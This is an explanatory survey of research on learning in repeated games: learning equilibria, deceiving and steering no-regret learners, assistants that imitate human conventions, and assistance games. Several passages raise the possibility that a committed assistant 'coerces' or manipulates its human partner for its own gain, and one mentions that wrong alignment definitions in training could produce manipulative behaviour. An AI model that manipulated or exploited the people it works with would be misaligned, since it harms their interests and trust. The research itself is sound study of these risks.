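A pair of algorithms that are best responses to each other is a *learning equilibrium*, a term that Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in 2003. Such an equilibrium can be good for everyone if the players choose their algorithms with that aim. In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, Clifton and Riché imagine people who each deploy a learning agent after agreeing on a measure of joint welfare, such as the sum of payoffs. Each agent learns the behaviour that maximises this measure and checks whether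 the other does too. If the other deviates, the agent spends the next block of rounds learning and applying the behaviour that hurts the other most, then returns to maximising joint welfare. Under some technical conditions, this is a learning equilibrium with high joint welfare, though possibly only a local optimum.

That proof requires that each agent can check whether the other is following the cooperative algorithm. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, Clifton and Riché replaced this check with a statistical test of the other agent's actions. Two agents using the test learned to cooperate. When one was paired with an ordinary selfish learner, it detected the learner's defections, so both ended up defecting.

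The agents also see each other's rewards, so nobody's type is hidden. If the agents had to rely on preferences reported by their owners, the owners might lie, as the seller did in bilateral trade. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues mention earlier work that found equilibria, in several classes of games, where people enter false preferences into their own no-regret agents.

### Identifying an opponent in order to exploit them

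Deng and colleagues showed in 2019 that a player who knows how a no-regret learner works can nearly always earn close to its own Stackelberg value by steering the learner towards the right response. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, which describes this result, also points out that earlier work on steering assumes that the player knows the learner's objectives, so hidden preferences can offer the learner some protection.

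Many common no-regret algorithms let the other player earn more than its Stackelberg value. They rarely use actions that would have done clearly worse against the other player's past behaviour, and an opponent who plans ahead can exploit this predictability. In repeated auctions, a seller can take almost all the value of the goods from a bidder who uses such an algorithm. No-swap-regret algorithms prevent this by limiting the other player to its Stackelberg value.

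*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies an even more predictable opponent, who responds only to how often the other player, the deceiver, has taken each action. In one of the paper's games, both players choose Heads or Tails. The opponent wins 1 from the deceiver if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. The opponent can also pass, which earns them a tiny amount and the deceiver nothing. The opponent always chooses whatever would have earned the most against the deceiver's past actions.

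The deceiver alternates between Tails and Heads. Whenever it has played both equally often, the opponent passes and the deceiver plays Tails. Tails is then ahead, so the opponent picks it in the next round, when the deceiver plays Heads. After the opening rounds, the deceiver gains 1 every second round, an average of 0.5 per round. The most it could average by announcing a fixed mix of actions is 0.

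Suppose now that the deceiver has a list of rules the opponent might be using. The opponent's strategy is hidden, but their payoffs need not be. If the rules involve no randomness and look back only $m$ rounds, the deceiver can identify the right one and then exploit it. It plays $m$ actions to which at least two of the remaining rules respond differently, watches the response, and crosses off at least one rule. With five rules and a memory of four rounds, identifying the rule takes about 20 rounds at most.

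Identification can be slow if the opponent randomises. To tell apart two rules that choose Heads 50% and 52% of the time in some situation, the deceiver would have to recreate that situation thousands of times. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore have the deceiver work out a sequence of $2m$ actions for each rule on the list. The first $m$ fill the opponent's memory, and the last $m$ would earn the most if the opponent were using that rule. Choosing among these sequences is treated as a *bandit* problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown average payouts. A standard bandit algorithm tries all the sequences and gradually concentrates on those that earn the most.

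The deceiver may never find out which rule the opponent uses, and it doesn't need to distinguish between two rules that call for equally profitable sequences. Over $T$ rounds and with a list of $F$ rules, it earns at least half of the best possible total, minus an amount on the order of $\sqrt{FmT}+m$ that becomes negligible per round as $T$ grows. It may get only half because it uses every other stretch of $m$ rounds to set up the opponent's memory. The guarantee also assumes that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that the players have a blank action that gives both of them a payoff of zero and can clear the memory.

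Both approaches work only if the opponent doesn't plan ahead. They would fail in the game with the stubborn and adaptable partners, because an adaptable partner who expects the learner to exploit them will act like a stubborn one. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' learner offers the opponent a menu instead of running tests. On this menu, no type gains by posing as another, and a type that picks an option no other type would pick reveals which type it is.

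Deception also seems to help less when the players' interests are not opposed. Ahmadi and colleagues generated random games and measured how much more the best deceptive sequence earned than the best fixed mix against the opponent from the Heads-or-Tails example. The gain was substantial in zero-sum games and consistently small in games where the two players' payoffs were drawn independently. Players with independent payoffs don't necessarily share goals, but their games allow more outcomes that both like than zero-sum games do.

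### If the list or the announcement fails

A learner that optimises for a list of types can do very badly with a type that isn't on it. Suppose the list contains only the adaptable partner, so the learner announces that it will always play Risky and expects a payoff of 2 a round. If the partner is actually stubborn, they play A, and the learner loses 32 a round for as long as it keeps playing Risky. Real people have preferences that no designer thought of, so this risk is hard to dismiss.

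The no-regret restriction gives the learner some protection against partners who are not on the list, because its guarantee covers them too. In this game a no-regret learner would move to Safe and get 1, but it can't make the threat that would earn it 2 from an adaptable partner. The guarantee also applies only to the learner's payoff, not to an unlisted partner's.

The partner also has to know the algorithm and respond to it perfectly. A person who doesn't know that the learner is committed to Risky might play A for a long time, hoping it will switch, and the learner would lose 32 in each of those rounds. Even people who know the algorithm may not behave as the menu predicts if they can't work out their best response. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that finding the best sequence of actions against the simple opponent in the Heads-or-Tails game is NP-hard in general, even approximately and even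 in zero-sum games.

An explicit offer makes this easier. The learner can describe the $k$ items, state the schedule of actions for each, and say what it will do if the partner departs from the schedule. The partner can then compare a short list of outcomes instead of analysing an algorithm, but still has to believe that the learner will respond to a departure as stated.

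## Learning to cooperate from records of other people cooperating

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' learner needs a list of the types it might meet and a partner who can work out the best reply to its algorithm. An AI assistant that joins a hospital as a second surgeon probably has neither, but it may have records of how the hospital's surgeons have worked with each other. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues calculate how many such records an assistant needs before it can cooperate with a surgeon it has never met, judged by that surgeon's welfare. At the start, the assistant knows neither the surgeon's preferences nor the conventions the hospital's surgeons share.

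Each record in the model covers one pair of surgeons over a series of $T$ operations and includes every choice of pace and both surgeons' types. The assistant then plays $T$ rounds with a new member of the same population, whose type it doesn't know. It has to learn more from the records than how to operate, because surgeons adjust to each other between operations, so a pace that is right after two cautious operations may be wrong after ten.

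### Consistency and compatibility

One of the model's two assumptions about the population is *consistency*, which means that every member is a no-regret learner. That is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a member's average external regret over the $T$ rounds is at most $\varepsilon$, regardless of the member's type or what the other player does.

*Compatibility* requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, two members paired together both average within $\varepsilon$ of their payoffs in some Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium of the stage game, meaning one that no other Nash equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call a population *socially intelligent* if it is both consistent and compatible.

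The experienced surgeon and her colleague can be consistent without being compatible. If both settle on a balanced pace, neither has any external regret, because that pair of choices is an equilibrium. But they get 6 each, and the cautious equilibrium would give them 7 each, so they are not compatible for any $\varepsilon$ below 1.

Members of a compatible population need some way to find the right equilibrium even though they start without knowing each other's types. The surgeons did this by gradually changing pace to show how experienced they were. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe a general version, which they call a *handshake protocol*:

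1. In the first $k$ rounds, each member plays a sequence of actions that encodes their type. With three paces, two rounds are enough to distinguish nine types.
2. Both then play the equilibrium that the group's convention assigns to this pair of types.
3. If the other player's opening was not a valid handshake, or if a member's own external regret later grows too large, the member switches to a standard no-regret algorithm for good.

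Step 3 protects members from an impostor who has copied the handshake. It has to tolerate some regret, because players in some equilibria randomise and can incur regret by chance. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret of an honest pair stays below about 187 over 1,000 rounds with 95% probability. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that members who follow such a protocol form a socially intelligent population.

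One defence of compatibility is that professions select for it, since a surgeon who could not work with colleagues would not remain a surgeon for long. Consistency is a strong demand because it has to hold with every possible partner, including a machine. Records of surgeons working with each other can't show whether they would adapt as well to a machine assistant.

To measure success, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues use *altruistic regret*. Let $u_P$ be the partner's payoff and $w$ what the partner would get in the Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium that is worst for them. Then

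$$R^{\text{alt}}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,w - u_P(a_t, b_t)\,\big].$$

An assistant that replaces the experienced surgeon and keeps the pair at a balanced pace has an altruistic regret of 1 per operation, because the colleague gets 7 in the only Pareto-optimal equilibrium. The benchmark uses the worst such equilibrium because compatibility doesn't guarantee a member more than that.

### Why neither assumption is enough alone

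Suppose first that the members are consistent but not compatible. They may never reveal their types, as in the game where one type of partner gets 2 from the assistant's action A and 4 from B, and the other type gets the reverse. These partners cannot affect their own payoffs, so they have no external regret whatever they do. They might all play B in every round, and then even millions of records would show no difference between the types. If the assistant tosses a coin between A and B, the partner gets 3 on average. The benchmark is 4, so the altruistic regret is 1 per round, and more records cannot reduce it.

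This partner has no reason to hide anything, unlike the seller who wants a higher price. The partner would even gain from revealing their type to an assistant that understood the signal. But external regret takes the assistant's actions as given, so a partner who never signals still counts as perfectly consistent.

Compatibility rules out this population, whose members always play B. In the same game, a player in the assistant's role gets 3 if the partner plays A and 1 if the partner plays B, so two such members fall well short of the efficient equilibrium, in which one gets 3 and the other 4. To reach that equilibrium, the member in the partner's role has to let the other know which action to take, and the records would then contain something to learn from.

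If the members are compatible but not consistent, nothing limits how they react to a mistake, and they may hurt themselves to punish it. An example is the game with a challenge and a secret reply, in which all but one of the $N$ actions give a payoff of 1. The group's *authentication protocol* in this game takes $k$ rounds. Each member's challenge is a nearly random sequence of $k-1$ actions with payoff 1, and the right reply in round $k$ is the one action that the group's code assigns to that challenge. After a wrong reply, the challenger takes the worthless action in all $T-k$ remaining rounds.

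Two members always answer correctly and earn 1 in every round. An assistant can copy the answer if the challenge is in its records. Otherwise it has to guess, and is right with probability $1/(N-1)$. With $K$ records, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that the expected altruistic regret of any assistant is at least

$$\frac{T-k}{e}\cdot\frac{N-2}{N-1}\cdot\min\left\{\frac12,\ \frac{(N-1)^{k-1}-1}{2K+1}\right\}.$$

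With 5 actions and a 10-round protocol, there are $4^9 = 262{,}144$ possible challenges. The minimum in the formula stays at 1/2 until the assistant has about 262,000 records, so until then the bound stays at about 0.14 for each round after the protocol. Lowering it to 0.01 takes about 3.6 million records, and each additional round of protocol multiplies these record counts by roughly four. The true loss can be higher than the bound. An assistant with no records guesses wrong three times in four, so the partner loses 0.75 a round on average.

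The numbers are so large because the code is arbitrary, and the right answer to one challenge gives no clue to the next. Human conventions usually have some pattern, so a newcomer who has seen how surgeons greet three colleagues can probably guess how they greet a fourth. An assistant that could recognise such patterns might need far fewer records, but no general guarantee can rely on them.

### When the population satisfies both assumptions

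A consistent partner would not punish anyone in this way, since taking a worthless action for 90 rounds means a regret of 90. Bandyopadhyay's *Multi-Agent Autonomous Decision Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses a story about a factory to illustrate why this helps. The factory buys new robots to work alongside old ones whose maker has gone out of business, but the old robots freeze whenever they meet a new one. Engineers discover that the old robots exchange complicated patterns of blinking lights and work normally with a new robot that copies the patterns perfectly. The patterns change each time the robots start up, so copying them indefinitely would take an impractical amount of data.

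Then someone reads the old maker's contract, which required the robots to maintain 99% of their best performance under any common failure. Broken lights are a common failure, so the engineers only have to run their tests for longer, until the old robots adapt to colleagues whose lights don't seem to work.

Adaptation is enough here because everyone knows what the robots are supposed to do. If the assistant doesn't know what its partner wants, the partner may get little even when it makes the best of whatever the assistant does. In the game with actions A and B, the assistant may never find out which action would help.

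Bandyopadhyay and colleagues combine the two constructions to prove a lower bound for socially intelligent populations. Members first authenticate each other for $k$ rounds. If this succeeds they exchange their types, and if it fails they fall back on consistent behaviour that reveals nothing. The expected altruistic regret is then at least of the order of

$$(T-k)\,\min\left\{\frac12,\ \frac{N^{k-2}-1}{2K+1}\right\}.$$

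The protocol's length $k$ is now limited. A member can lose up to 1 per round while following it, and consistency allows a total regret of only $\varepsilon T$, so $k$ can be only slightly larger than $\varepsilon T$. With 5 actions, 100 rounds and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the longest possible protocol has 11 rounds, and the bound starts to fall at about 2 million records. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it has 6 rounds, and the bound starts to fall at about 600 records. The less regret members tolerate, the shorter their arbitrary protocols must be. But an assistant with no records can't be sure of cooperating even with a socially intelligent population.

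### Imitate, then commit

With a partner who might punish any mistake forever, an assistant would have to imitate a member perfectly until the last round. With a socially intelligent partner it can stop much earlier. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call their method *imitate-then-commit*:

1. The assistant chooses an imitation period of $\tilde T$ rounds, shorter than $T$. For every history up to that length in its records, it notes how often members took each action next.
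2. It plays $\tilde T$ rounds with the new partner and chooses its actions with these frequencies. If it reaches a history that is not in the records, it picks an action at random.
3. It looks back over these rounds and draws one of the partner's actions, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which the partner took it.
4. It works out how often it took each of its own actions in the rounds when the partner took the drawn action. It plays this mix in every remaining round.

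Suppose the assistant takes the experienced surgeon's role and imitates for ten operations. Both were cautious in eight of them and worked at a balanced pace in the other two, so the colleague has averaged 6.8. The assistant then commits to the cautious pace with probability 0.8 and to the balanced pace with probability 0.2. A colleague who responds as well as possible gets 7 if the pace is cautious and 6 if it is balanced, which also averages 6.8.

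If the assistant had instead kept mixing the two paces, with 80% cautious and 20% balanced operations, the colleague's best response would have earned only 6.6, because the colleague could not have matched the assistant's pace every time. The assistant therefore first draws one of the partner's actions.

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, an earlier version of the work, prove that the partner never loses by this step if they respond optimally. Let $z_{ij}$ be the share of imitated rounds in which the assistant took action $i$ and the partner took $j$, let $z_j$ be the partner's total share of $j$, and let $x_j$ be the mix that the assistant plays after drawing $j$. Then

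$$\sum_j z_j \max_b u_P(x_j, b)\ \ge\ \sum_j z_j\, u_P(x_j, j)\ =\ \sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\, u_P(i,j).$$

The left side is the partner's expected payoff from a best response to the commitment, and the right side is the partner's average payoff during the imitation. The inequality holds because the partner could always respond to $x_j$ with $j$, and may have a better response.

The argument uses both assumptions. Compatibility makes the imitated rounds good for the partner if the assistant imitates well, and consistency leads the partner to respond well to the commitment. The assistant never has to identify the partner's type. It relies on the group's conventions to bring the pair to an outcome that suits the partner, and then does its part to keep them there.

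Consistency limits the partner's regret over the whole game, but not separately over the rounds after the commitment. A partner who did very well early on can therefore respond to the commitment late and still have little regret overall. The partner can lose at most what they earned in the imitated rounds by delaying, so the delay matters little if the imitation period is a small part of the relationship.

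### How many records the guarantee needs

Suppose the population is consistent with constants $\varepsilon_0$ and $\delta_0$ over $T$ rounds and compatible with constants $\varepsilon_1$ and $\delta_1$ over $\tilde T$ rounds. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues then prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R^{\text{alt}}_T}{T}\right]\ \le\ \delta(K)+\varepsilon_1+\delta_1+\frac{T-\tilde T}{T}\,(\varepsilon_0+\delta_0),\qquad \delta(K)=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{N^{2(\tilde T+1)}\,\tilde T\log K}{K}\right\}.$$

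The term $\delta(K)$ bounds the statistical difference between the assistant's first rounds with a partner and those of two real members. When $\delta(K)$ is 1, the guarantee is vacuous because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The exponent contains the imitation period $\tilde T$, not the whole horizon $T$, so a longer relationship does not require more records if the imitation period stays the same.

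The requirement is still large. With 2 actions and 5 imitated rounds, $N^{2(\tilde T+1)}$ is $2^{12} = 4{,}096$, and the assistant needs about 255,000 records before $\delta(K)$ falls below 1. It needs about 3.1 million to bring $\delta(K)$ down to 0.1. The number grows quickly with more actions or a longer imitation period:

| Actions | Imitated rounds | Records before the guarantee begins to apply |
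|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 255,000 |
| 3 | 5 | 47 million |
| 2 | 10 | 860 million |
| 2 | 100 | about $10^{65}$ |

The last row applies the same formula to an assistant that imitates through all of a 100-round relationship. Stopping after five rounds requires far fewer pairs of surgeons, but it still requires 47 million, more than any hospital has.

These numbers of records are sufficient but not necessary, and they are probably far too high. With 2 actions and 5 rounds, the assistant can face only 341 different histories when choosing an action. Far fewer than 255,000 records could cover most of the common ones.

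A short imitation period has its own drawback, because two members must be close to an efficient equilibrium on average by the end of it. If their handshake takes two rounds and earns nothing, they may fall short by 0.4 a round over five rounds, but only by 0.2 over ten. Doubling the period halves this loss but raises the number of records from 255,000 to 860 million.

More records also cannot remove the terms in the bound that come from the population's imperfections. Suppose $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ are each 0.05, $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ are each 0.01, and the assistant imitates for 5 of 100 rounds. Even with the 36 million records that bring $\delta(K)$ down to 0.01, the guarantee allows a regret of about 0.13 a round.

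### What low altruistic regret can hide

An assistant with no altruistic regret may still leave both players badly off. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game, so it is the benchmark. Two players who defect forever meet this benchmark but earn half of what they would have earned by cooperating.

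The assumption of consistency makes it hard to require more. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate throughout each have an external regret of 1 per round, so they don't count as socially intelligent. Yet most people would say they cooperate better than two defectors. The theory excludes groups that rely on this kind of reciprocity.

Altruistic regret also leaves out the assistant's own payoff. If the assistant always cooperates in this game, a no-regret partner learns to defect and gets 3 a round. The altruistic regret is then −2 a round, better than under mutual cooperation, but the assistant gets nothing and their combined payoff falls from 4 to 3. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues expect that in practical tasks, outcomes with low regret for the partner will usually have low regret for the assistant too. That seems plausible for two surgeons who operate on the same patient, but less so for a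 buyer and a seller.

The benchmark can be low even when every efficient outcome is an equilibrium. Suppose a person and an assistant have to agree on a morning or an evening meeting, and both get nothing if they don't. The morning is worth 3 to the person and 1 to the assistant, and the evening is worth 1 to the person and 3 to the assistant. Both meetings are Pareto-optimal equilibria, so the benchmark for the person is the lower payoff, 1. If they always meet in the evening, the person gets a third of what a morning meeting would give, but the assistant still has no altruistic regret.

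After the imitation period the assistant stops reacting, so the person has to do all the adapting. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues write of trying to "coerce" the human partner, and the quotation marks are theirs. The word sounds harsher than the outcome, since a partner who adapts well ends up about as well off as in the imitated rounds, or better. But the assistant will carry on as before even if those rounds were unrepresentative or the person's preferences later change.

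The method relies on the same predictability that lets an opponent exploit a no-regret learner, and an assistant could use it for its own benefit. In later work, Bandyopadhyay defines a *Stackelberg regret*, which compares the assistant's payoff with the payoff it could have got from the best commitment if it had known the partner's type. He reports that in some cases no strategy can reduce this regret to zero, because people may cooperate well without fully revealing their types. For example, two types of surgeon may both like a cautious pace best and differ only in their second choice, so their types stay hidden as long as they work cautiously.

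Bandyopadhyay therefore suggests a weaker standard, *manipulator regret*. It compares the assistant only with strategies that may do anything for an initial period and must then commit, so it accounts for how much the partner's early behaviour can reveal. This standard, too, counts only the assistant's payoff, not the partner's. He acknowledges that treating language model training as a cooperative game could lead to manipulative behaviour if developers choose the wrong definition of alignment.

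The records must also include what each person wanted, because Loftin and colleagues have the assistant look up members' actions by history and type together. With ten types, two actions and five imitated rounds, their bound requires about 17 million records instead of 255,000 to bring the imitation error below 1. Hospital files may list a surgeon's years of experience, but they are unlikely to list preferences that colleagues only discovered by working together.

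The published version avoids this by averaging over types, so the assistant doesn't need to know its own type. It then acts like a randomly chosen member and may signal preferences it doesn't have. For example, an experienced surgeon who mistakes the assistant for a beginner might slow down for its sake, even though it has no preference about pace.

### The case for conversational assistants

Çelikok and colleagues apply these ideas to assistants built on large language models. They argue that developers train such assistants mostly on short interactions, while people want to work with them for months. In their story of the software firm, the team lead spends weeks teaching the assistant to show empathy and give constructive feedback, yet it still sends terse, impersonal updates whenever pressure rises.

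They see two technical problems in this story. One is that the right behaviour depends on a long history, which an assistant may not have learned to take fully into account. The other is that people behave differently when an assistant departs even slightly from what they expect of a human colleague. The team stopped mentioning their personal constraints, which they might never have done with a human. Training data from conversations between people would then contain few examples of this silence, so the assistant would have had little chance to learn that it should ask.

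A model that imitates people almost perfectly can still fail, because each small error may lead to a situation its training data does not cover. Çelikok and colleagues conclude that direct imitation, including supervised fine-tuning on human conversations, may not be the best training objective. They propose deriving objectives from game theory instead, by modelling how people communicate and adapt to each other over a long time.

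The mathematics supports this only in outline. If an assistant chose from just 1,000 possible messages and imitated people for two exchanges, $N^{2(\tilde T+1)}$ would be $10^{18}$. Real language models can handle new conversations by generalising from similar ones, whereas the imitator in the theorem treats every new history as unfamiliar. The bounds are therefore a poor guide to how much data such a model would need.

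The proposed method also fits the story poorly. The team lead complains that the assistant doesn't respond to guidance, but an assistant that commits to a fixed mix of actions after the first few weeks wouldn't respond either. The team lead also doesn't fit the assumptions, because she eventually gives up on the assistant for good, and a consistent partner would have to come back if the assistant became useful again. Çelikok and colleagues mention permanent disengagement as a safe strategy a person might adopt, but their guarantee doesn't cover people who do this.

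An assistant may also be able to learn a convention without records if the partner is willing to teach it. Bandyopadhyay describes a warehouse robot that carries pallets while a person calls out "up", "down", "left" or "right". The person is looking at a map, and the robot doesn't know which way the map is turned. It could learn all four words by moving once in each direction and letting the person name each move. This takes four moves instead of thousands of records, but it works only if the person understands what the robot is trying to find out and tolerates a few moves that don't help carry the pallets.

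## Assistance games, in which the goal is shared but only the person knows it

The warehouse robot could learn its partner's words in four moves because both wanted the pallets in the right place, so neither had a reason to mislead the other. An *assistance game* models such a relationship between a person and an assistant. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. Neither would gain from the kind of concealment that made the buyer and the seller miss so many trades. But they can still lose reward if the person has too few ways to express what she wants or if they take a long time to understand each other.

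### Actions that carry messages

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), describes an early version in which an assistant watches a person pursue a hidden goal and looks for actions that help. They model the surroundings, the goal and the person's way of pursuing it as one *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the standard model for making a series of decisions with incomplete information. They prove that finding the best help is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a predictable effect, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli also study a milder version in which the person can easily ignore an action that doesn't help.

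In these models, the person is part of the environment and never changes her behaviour to make her goal clearer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes her a second player. Ordinary *inverse reinforcement learning* infers what someone wants from their behaviour, assuming they act as well as they can for themselves. In the cooperative version, the person knows that the assistant is watching and that both will receive her reward, so she has a reason to teach it, even if teaching makes her less efficient at the task.

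Their example is a person and an assistant who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items. The assistant sees them and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose that $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples, and that the assistant assumes she simply made whatever was worth the most to her:

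| Person makes | Worth | Assistant infers | Assistant makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | She prefers staples, with $\theta$ around 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | She likes both equally | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains about 4 from the assistant's turn. In the best equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). A person who ignored the assistant would make one of each only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

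Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the two would earn 69.278 if the assistant knew $\theta$, 69.272 if the person taught the assistant, and 69.000 if she ignored it. Not knowing $\theta$ therefore lowers their earnings by only 0.006 when she teaches. When she ignores the assistant, they earn 0.278 less, nearly all of it because she doesn't use her action to signal $\theta$.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person who steers a robot across a grid in which some areas are worth more than others. An efficient demonstrator goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest, while a demonstrator who is teaching also visits the other good area. In tests with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, robots that had watched the teaching demonstrations lost less reward when they later acted alone.

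Finding the best pair of strategies is hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the game can be treated as a POMDP for an imaginary coordinator, who only has to track the state of the world and the assistant's beliefs. But this coordinator has to tell the person what to do for every preference she might have. With ten actions and six possible preferences, there are already a million such plans. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the computation exponentially by using the fact that the person has no uncertainty about the game. In the larger games this let them solve, the person still teaches and the assistant still benefits from interpreting her actions as teaching.

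### Two players without a common language

An optimal pair of strategies helps only if both players adopt the same pair. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study two players who start without any agreement about what the person's actions mean. Nature first fixes a sequence of preferences $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$. Each round then has three steps:

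1. The person sees her current preference $\theta_t$ and takes an action $h_t$.
2. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds with $a_t$.
3. Both receive a reward $r(h_t, a_t; \theta_t)$ between 0 and 1. The assistant sees this reward but can't tell what a different response would have earned. The person can, because she knows her preference.

The person's preference may change from round to round, unlike $\theta$ in the paperclip game. For example, an office worker might want tea, coffee or juice on any given day and be able to ring one of two bells to call an assistant. The right drink is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. If the assistant brings tea after the first bell and coffee after the second, the worker can get the right drink every day except when they want juice. Swapping the bells would work just as well, so the worker and the assistant have to find a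 convention.

A policy $\pi_H$ for the person assigns an action to each preference, and a policy $\pi_A$ for the assistant assigns a response to each action. *Assistance regret* compares the players with the best pair of policies in hindsight:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\,\pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H(\theta_t),\, \pi_A(\pi_H(\theta_t));\, \theta_t\big) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(h_t, a_t; \theta_t).$$

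The factor $\alpha$ is the fraction of the best pair's reward that the players should match. If the worker wants each drink on 30 of 90 days, the best pair earns 60. Players who earn 45 have a regret of 15 when $\alpha = 1$. When $\alpha = 0.63$, the target is about 38, so they exceed it by about 7.

An assistant who could read the worker's mind would earn 90. The best pair earns 30 less because it has only two bells for three drinks. Assistance regret does not count this loss, because it measures players against the best pair. Players with zero assistance regret can therefore still have a cost of not knowing of 1/3 a day.

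### The search for a good pair

The number of policy pairs grows very quickly. With 10 preferences, 5 actions for the person and 10 responses for the assistant, there are nearly a trillion pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues first imagine a single decision-maker that controls both players, so the players don't have to agree on a pair and the only remaining problem is searching for a good one.

Suppose the assistant brings trays instead of single drinks, and the worker has six equally frequent wishes. Tray A satisfies wishes 1 to 3, tray B satisfies wishes 4 to 6, and tray C satisfies wishes 2 to 5. There are still two bells. The search then goes as follows:

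1. Fix the assistant's response to each bell. The worker's best policy is now obvious, since for any wish she should ring whichever bell brings the better tray. Only the assistant's policy remains to be found.
2. Write that policy as a list, such as "bell 1: tray A, bell 2: tray C".
3. Value the list, for each wish, by its best entry. Extra entries then have diminishing returns. Tray A satisfies three wishes on its own but adds only one to a list that already contains tray C. Mathematicians call functions with this property *submodular* and have good approximation methods for them.
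4. Allow fractions, such as half of tray A and half of tray C for the same bell. Credit each wish with the sum of the fractions that satisfy it, up to a maximum of 1. Standard learning methods can handle this smoother problem quickly.
5. Draw an actual tray for each bell at random, guided by the fractions.

The last step, drawing a tray at random for each bell, can lose reward. Suppose each of ten bells has a one-tenth share of a tray that satisfies some wish. The shares add up to full credit for the wish, but when each bell's tray is drawn separately, the chance that at least one bell brings the right tray is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. As the number of bells grows, this chance falls toward $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the random draw keeps at least $1 - 1/e$ of the credit on average. The single mind therefore earns at least 63% of what the best pair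 earns, apart from a regret that grows only with $\sqrt{T}$ while it learns which preferences are common.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms can solve problems almost all computer scientists consider too hard for them. The proof uses the fact that choosing trays for $k$ bells is the same problem as choosing $k$ sets that together cover as many elements as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some choice covers everything from cases where every choice covers at most slightly more than 63%. A learner with a better guarantee would make it possible to distinguish them, by letting it play with randomly drawn wishes and checking whether any of its policy pairs satisfies clearly more than 63% of those wishes.

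This applies to the hardest large games. With two bells and three trays there are only nine lists, so the worker can check them all and find that trays A and B satisfy every wish. The approximation loses at most 37%, and a typical office would probably lose much less.

### Getting both players to use it

A real worker cannot set the assistant's policy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the person run the single mind's algorithm on her own, feed it her past preferences, and play her half of whatever pair it recommends. The assistant keeps a separate learning rule for each of her actions and adjusts it to the rewards that follow. The total regret then has a simple bound:

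$$R_T^{\alpha} \;\le\; R_T^{\text{joint}} + R_T^{\text{track}}(S) + \delta T.$$

The first term is what the single mind would lose if it controlled both players. The second is what the assistant loses by relearning its half when the person's plan changes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the plan changes at most $S$ times. Setting $\delta = 1/T$ reduces the last term to 1.

So the person should change her plan rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly when she does. A new random draw in step 5 every day could change the trays even when the fractions stay the same, so the person reuses a single draw throughout. With a suitable learning method, her plan then changes only about $\sqrt{T}$ times, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the game.

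Together these rules bring the players to 63% of the best pair's reward with a regret that grows as $T^{3/4}$. If the two share a code before they start, the regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. The code has a random sequence of actions that serves as an alarm, and a way to spell out any policy for the assistant in further actions. Whenever the person changes her plan, she plays the alarm and then spells out the assistant's new policy, so the assistant doesn't have to discover it by trial and error. With 4 actions, 16 responses and a million rounds, the alarm takes 20 rounds and the policy takes 8. The chance that her ordinary actions ever match the alarm is at most one in a million.

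The loss per round, beyond the 37%, shrinks at these rates:

| Rounds | Without a code, $T^{-1/4}$ | With a code, $T^{-1/2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

These figures leave out logarithms, constants and the size of the game, which matter a great deal. With two actions and two responses, and with the unstated constants set to 1, the full formulas give no useful guarantee until about 260 million rounds without a code and 2 million with one. The formulas are upper limits, though, and two people with two bells would surely need fewer rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary. The $\sqrt{T}$ cannot be improved, because even an assistant who only has to learn which of two preferences is more common needs that long. It is not known whether players can reach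 this rate without a code.

The losses have different sources and different remedies:

| Source | Loss per round | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer actions than preferences | 1/3 for three equally frequent drinks and two bells (not part of assistance regret) | More actions to signal with |
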